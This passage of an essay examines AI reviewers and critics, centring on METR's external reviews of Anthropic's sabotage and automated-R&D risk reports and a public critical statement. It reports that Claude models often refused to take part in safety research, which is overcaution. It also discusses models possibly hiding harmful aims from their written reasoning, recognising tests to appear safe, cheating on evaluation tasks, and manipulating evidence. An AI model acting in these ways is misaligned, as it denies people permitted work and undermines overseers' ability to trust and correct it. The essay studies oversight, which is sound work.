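| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 1% | 26% | 41% |

(The figures for plans are from the standard prompt.)

Whether a model is lenient or harsh therefore depends on the setting. The instructions explain some of the difference, since Mahmud warned the models not to assume that well-formed code was correct, while Ho's standard prompt was neutral.

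The task probably matters too. A circuit has to satisfy every line of a specification, so one mistaken objection is enough to reject it. If a model checks 20 points and wrongly faults each one 2% of the time, it will reject a third of correct circuits. This fits Mahmud's finding that longer, more complicated designs caused the most false rejections. A research plan has no such specification, and its weakness may be an omission, such as a missing comparison group. A model that looks for contradictions will find none and approve the plan. But GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1% when Ho and colleagues inserted experiments that plainly did not match the hypothesis into 100 sound plans.

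The prompt matters less when the reviewer can tell good work from bad. Claude Haiku 5.5 could do this on the circuits, and it rarely faulted good ones or passed bad ones. With a weaker model, the prompt mainly affects which of these two mistakes it makes.

The same aggressive prompt improved Claude Opus 4.6 and made GPT-5.4 useless, so an organisation can't rely on others' results from a different model or task. It should first try its critic on its own past work, including some that proved sound and some that later failed. Real failures make a better test than planted errors. On 42 circuit designs for which Mahmud had both real and artificial bugs, the models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones.

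## An AI developer's risk report and its reviewers

The AI reviewers of code and papers examined work with flaws that somebody had planted or confirmed. There is no list of known flaws for a developer's claim that its own model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has made that claim in several published reports and asked employees and outsiders to look for flaws in them. The outside reviews record which objections the critics raised and which ones led Anthropic to revise. They can't be used to measure recall, because nobody knows what the reviewers missed, and they provide only limited evidence about precision.

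### What the 2025 report concluded

The pilot report by Anthropic (2025) was about *sabotage risk*, the risk that a model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. The company judged the risk from Claude Opus 4 to be "very low, but not completely negligible". It gave no number because it didn't think anyone understood the dangers well enough to agree on one.

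The case rested on the claims that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next. The report then went through nine routes to catastrophe, such as tampering with safety research or distorting decisions inside a government. Anthropic was least able to rule out the model leaking the company's secrets, which was also the route furthest from direct catastrophe.

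In a talk, the lead author said the work took about six months and involved talking to hundreds of people (Bowman, 2025, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*). The team noticed a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking and that mattered to two or three of the nine routes. So the team found some flaws before any critic saw a draft, just because it had to write the argument down.

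### Who looked for holes

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote the internal review. Its leader described the team's role in *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*. Other staff test the models and build the safeguards, and the team then looks for flaws in their work as a "second line of defense" before the chief executive and another senior officer decide what to do. Like the Israeli devil's advocate unit, the team can raise concerns directly with the people in charge. It also builds models that misbehave on purpose, partly so that it can demonstrate a danger if the company ought to pause. Its members have a professional interest in finding problems, but Anthropic pays their salaries.

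The outside reviewer was METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic chose it, and Bowman said the two had no financial relationship. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) states that METR received the unredacted report on 20 August 2025, along with a draft of the internal review and other private material, and could question staff on a shared messaging channel. METR commented on the final version, dated 26 October. A nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic check the review before publication, but Anthropic made no changes.

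Neither reviewer was an assigned critic in the strict sense, because both were free to agree. There is no sign that either disbelieved the conclusion beforehand, so they weren't clearly sincere critics either. They most resembled the AI critics in Elasky's experiments, which could endorse a solution or attack it.

### An error that took a question to find

METR's most useful contribution was to ask whether training had discouraged Claude models from writing certain things in the reasoning they produce before they answer. Anthropic relies partly on this reasoning to notice bad intentions, and such pressure from training would make it a less trustworthy guide. Anthropic first replied that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

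This was a real flaw, and a critic with only the public report would have had little chance of finding it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) credits the two reviews and its own drafting with changes to how Anthropic trains its models.

METR also wanted to check the company's answers against the memories of employees who had not seen those answers. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistency. If one in ten of the relevant employees knew of a misstatement and would mention it, one interview would have a 10% chance of revealing it, and twenty would have an 88% chance.

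METR agreed that the risk was very low, but still had three objections that it called significant, meaning that they added real uncertainty without overturning the conclusion:

- Opus 4 might have harmful aims that did not show up in its written reasoning.
- It might recognise that it was being tested more often than Anthropic allowed for, which would weaken the evidence of good behaviour.
- Anthropic had not explained how it decided that some kinds of sabotage, such as corrupting training data, were too complex for the model.

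Bowman and colleagues replied that they largely agreed with both reviews but did not endorse every concern. They thought more time would have resolved some of the disagreements but preferred to publish without waiting for consensus.

### The 2026 reviews

METR reviewed two more of Anthropic's arguments in 2026. One was a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The other was a section of a wider risk report in which Anthropic argued that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research.

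| | 2025 pilot | Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review period | 20 Aug – 26 Oct 2025 | 11 Feb – 4 Mar 2026 | 6 Mar – 27 Apr 2026 |
| Issues before revisions | 6 significant, 17 minor | 8 significant, 15 minor | 5 significant, 4 minor |
| Issues after revisions | 3 significant, 9 minor | 6 significant, 9 minor | 4 significant, 3 minor |
| METR accepted the conclusion | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not on the report's evidence |
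| Anthropic's control over publication | Check for confidential material | Redaction and a veto | Redaction and a veto |

(The pilot's first count comes from an earlier draft of METR's review, and some of the final issues were new. The last column's second count assumes revisions that Anthropic was expected to make.)

In 2026 METR published two versions of each review. One assessed the report as METR first received it, and the other took Anthropic's revisions into account. METR (2026) recommended the original version to readers. Readers can compare the two versions to see which objections Anthropic acted on, whereas the pilot review gave only totals.

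METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also gives a rare hint about precision. Besides the 23 issues in the table, METR had raised three that it withdrew once Anthropic privately supplied more information. A critic without that information would have kept all three objections. Anthropic's revisions then removed eight of the 23 issues, leaving 15. Whether Anthropic fixed an issue doesn't show whether METR was right about it, since a company can fix a harmless sentence to please a reviewer and leave a serious problem alone because it is hard to fix.

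The two main disagreements were familiar. METR thought the model might behave well in tests because it recognised them, and pointed to bad behaviour already seen, including cheating on METR's own tasks. It also thought Anthropic had produced little evidence of what the model could not do. METR recorded its view as "uncertain" on the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests.

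METR still accepted the overall conclusion, but said that some of its confidence came from the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it decided to release the model. A review finished before the release would therefore have been less reassuring, but it might have been more useful.

### Sixteen employees and one missing answer

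The most critical of the three is METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Most of Anthropic's tests of whether a model could automate R&D had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of them thought so.

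Five of them had at first given a more worrying answer, three saying it was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five to clarify what they meant, and afterwards counted all of them as saying no. METR had no reason to think the company had pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But because Anthropic followed up only the worrying answers, it would have missed any employee who had misread the question and given too reassuring an answer.

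The answer options were a bigger problem. The most reassuring one was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%, the survey would have produced the same unanimous result, even though 40% is far from "very low".

One of the five had also never directly answered the question. METR objected to counting this person as a no, and expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR's own review of the sabotage report, finished in March, had repeated the error by stating that all five had changed their answers. METR learned otherwise only when Anthropic shared more about the follow-up. Even a capable reviewer with the unredacted report can repeat a mistake if the report doesn't contain the evidence of it.

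METR concluded that the section's evidence was inadequate, and that on this evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed only because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR therefore judged the argument separately from the conclusion. A reviewer who had come to side with the company, as hired experts tend to do, might have let the weak argument pass because the conclusion seemed right, while an opponent might have used it as proof that the conclusion was wrong.

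### The current policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, has required regular risk reports since February 2026. Under an addition made on 29 April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of the company's board, can request an outside review and must approve the company's choice of reviewer (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, contains a firmer plan for the most capable models, under which at least one "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested external party" would review the reports. A model reaches this level if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. For other models, the company only "aims" to have outsiders review its reports. Anthropic warns in the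 policy that, by the time models are that capable, AI might be doing much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and might be able to manipulate the evidence. That seems late to start insisting on outside review, which took METR and Anthropic several attempts to organise even for Opus 4.

The next report came out in August 2026. It ran to 186 pages and raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* noted that the trust had the power to request an outside review of this report but had not done so. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger thezvi urged the trust to request one next time.

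The August report also disclosed a gap in the company's filters against chemical and biological misuse, which had lasted eleven months before anyone at Anthropic noticed. METR had not reviewed the chemical and biological sections of the February report. We can't tell whether it would have found the gap if it had, but a reviewer is unlikely to find flaws in sections it wasn't asked to read.

### Reviewers who run their own tests

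METR's reviews start from the developer's argument, so they tend to focus on the dangers and evidence the developer chose. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs its own experiments. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company and checked whether they tried to sabotage safety research. One of the models was a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

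Souly and colleagues confirmed no sabotage in any of the four models they tested, but found that two Claude models often refused to take part in safety research. Anthropic later reported that Opus 4.6 refused much less. METR at first objected that the company had not explained the improvement, but withdrew the objection after receiving a private explanation. Souly and colleagues could find the refusals without knowing how Anthropic trained the models, but METR needed access to the company to learn why refusals had become less frequent.

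METR has also tried writing the assessment itself. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. An assessor who writes the assessment can ask about dangers that a developer left out and compare companies, but still needs their cooperation.

### Sincere critics without the files

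On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a very different criticism. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, of weakening its safety pledges, and of lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement had more than 1,000 signers six days later.

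The signers come from different camps. They include Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that AI could kill everyone, and Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented AI debate. Guillaume Verdon, better known as Beff Jezos, also signed. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) links him to e/acc, a movement that wants faster AI development. Agreement among people who usually disagree is more informative than agreement within a hand-picked panel like Team B. But people sign a short statement for different reasons, and a list of signers leaves out everyone who read the statement and declined to sign.

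Anyone can check some of the accusations without private documents. Anthropic did weaken a pledge. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes an earlier commitment to pause development in some circumstances, and the company says in its current policy that it can't commit on its own to the protections it recommends for the whole industry. The statement's claim that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly" is harder to defend, because the company announced the new policy and published its reasons.

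Anthropic's main reason is also its answer to the charge of racing. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The signers call this reckless. Even full access to Anthropic's files would not settle the dispute, which depends on what rival companies would do and on how much risk anyone may impose on the public.

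The statement and METR's reviews therefore hardly overlap. METR asked whether particular models were likely to cause a catastrophe, and found a mistaken assurance about training and a miscounted survey answer, neither of which the signers could have found. The signers asked whether a company that fears this technology should be building it, which was outside METR's assignment. Their conviction gave them a reason to raise that question in public, and they could publish their answer without anyone's permission, but conviction did not enable them to check whether the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low.

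### Employees with doubts

An employee who came to doubt that a model was safe could have both the conviction and the access. Suppose an engineer ran a test that an unreleased model failed, and thought the company's risk report played down the result. The engineer would have reached this view through their own work, as Sergeant "V" did in Israel, and would know which test the model had failed.

An outside reviewer would probably not ask about that test unless somebody mentioned it. If the engineer went to the press instead, readers could not check the claim or tell how many colleagues disagreed.

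Anthropic has a procedure for reporting breaches of its safety policy, and in early 2026 it added a way for staff to make informal inquiries. An employee who believes that the company is following its policy but that the policy is too weak has no breach to report, so a confidential interview with an outside reviewer would suit them better. METR's single interview in 2025 was a start. The reviewer should probably choose most of the people it interviews, since employees who volunteer through a company channel may not be the most worried.

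### Should a developer choose its own reviewers?

Anthropic has a reasonable case for choosing its own reviewers. A useful reviewer has to see how the company trains and protects its models, and a leak could help rivals or criminals. Few organisations have the technical skill, and reviewers need time to work out what to ask for. METR considered the publication check reasonable for the pilot and thought the redactions struck a fair balance. Anthropic's conduct also supports its case, because the company published critical reviews of its evidence and revised its reports in response.

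The case against is that Anthropic picked the reviewer, supplied most of the evidence and, in 2026, could have blocked publication of either review. METR took no money from the company, but it needs access to do this work and may not be invited back if it causes too much trouble. All of METR's reviews accepted the company's conclusion, which is informative only if METR would have disagreed had the risk been high, and no case has yet tested that.

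The company's veto over the review was less dangerous because METR was free to tell people that a review was under way. If the review had then not appeared, people would have known that something was wrong. METR wants future agreements to let the company remove sensitive details but not block a review, which would be better.

Letting the trust approve the reviewer helps with the choice only if the trust asks for reviews. It could also ask for a second reviewer who already doubts the company, on the same confidentiality terms as METR. "Disinterested" ordinarily means having nothing to gain, so a signer of the November statement with no stake in a rival might qualify. Irving, for instance, has spent years on how to supervise AI models and would know what to ask for. If Anthropic worries that such a reviewer would object to everything, it could answer each objection in public, and METR could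 check the answers against the same files.
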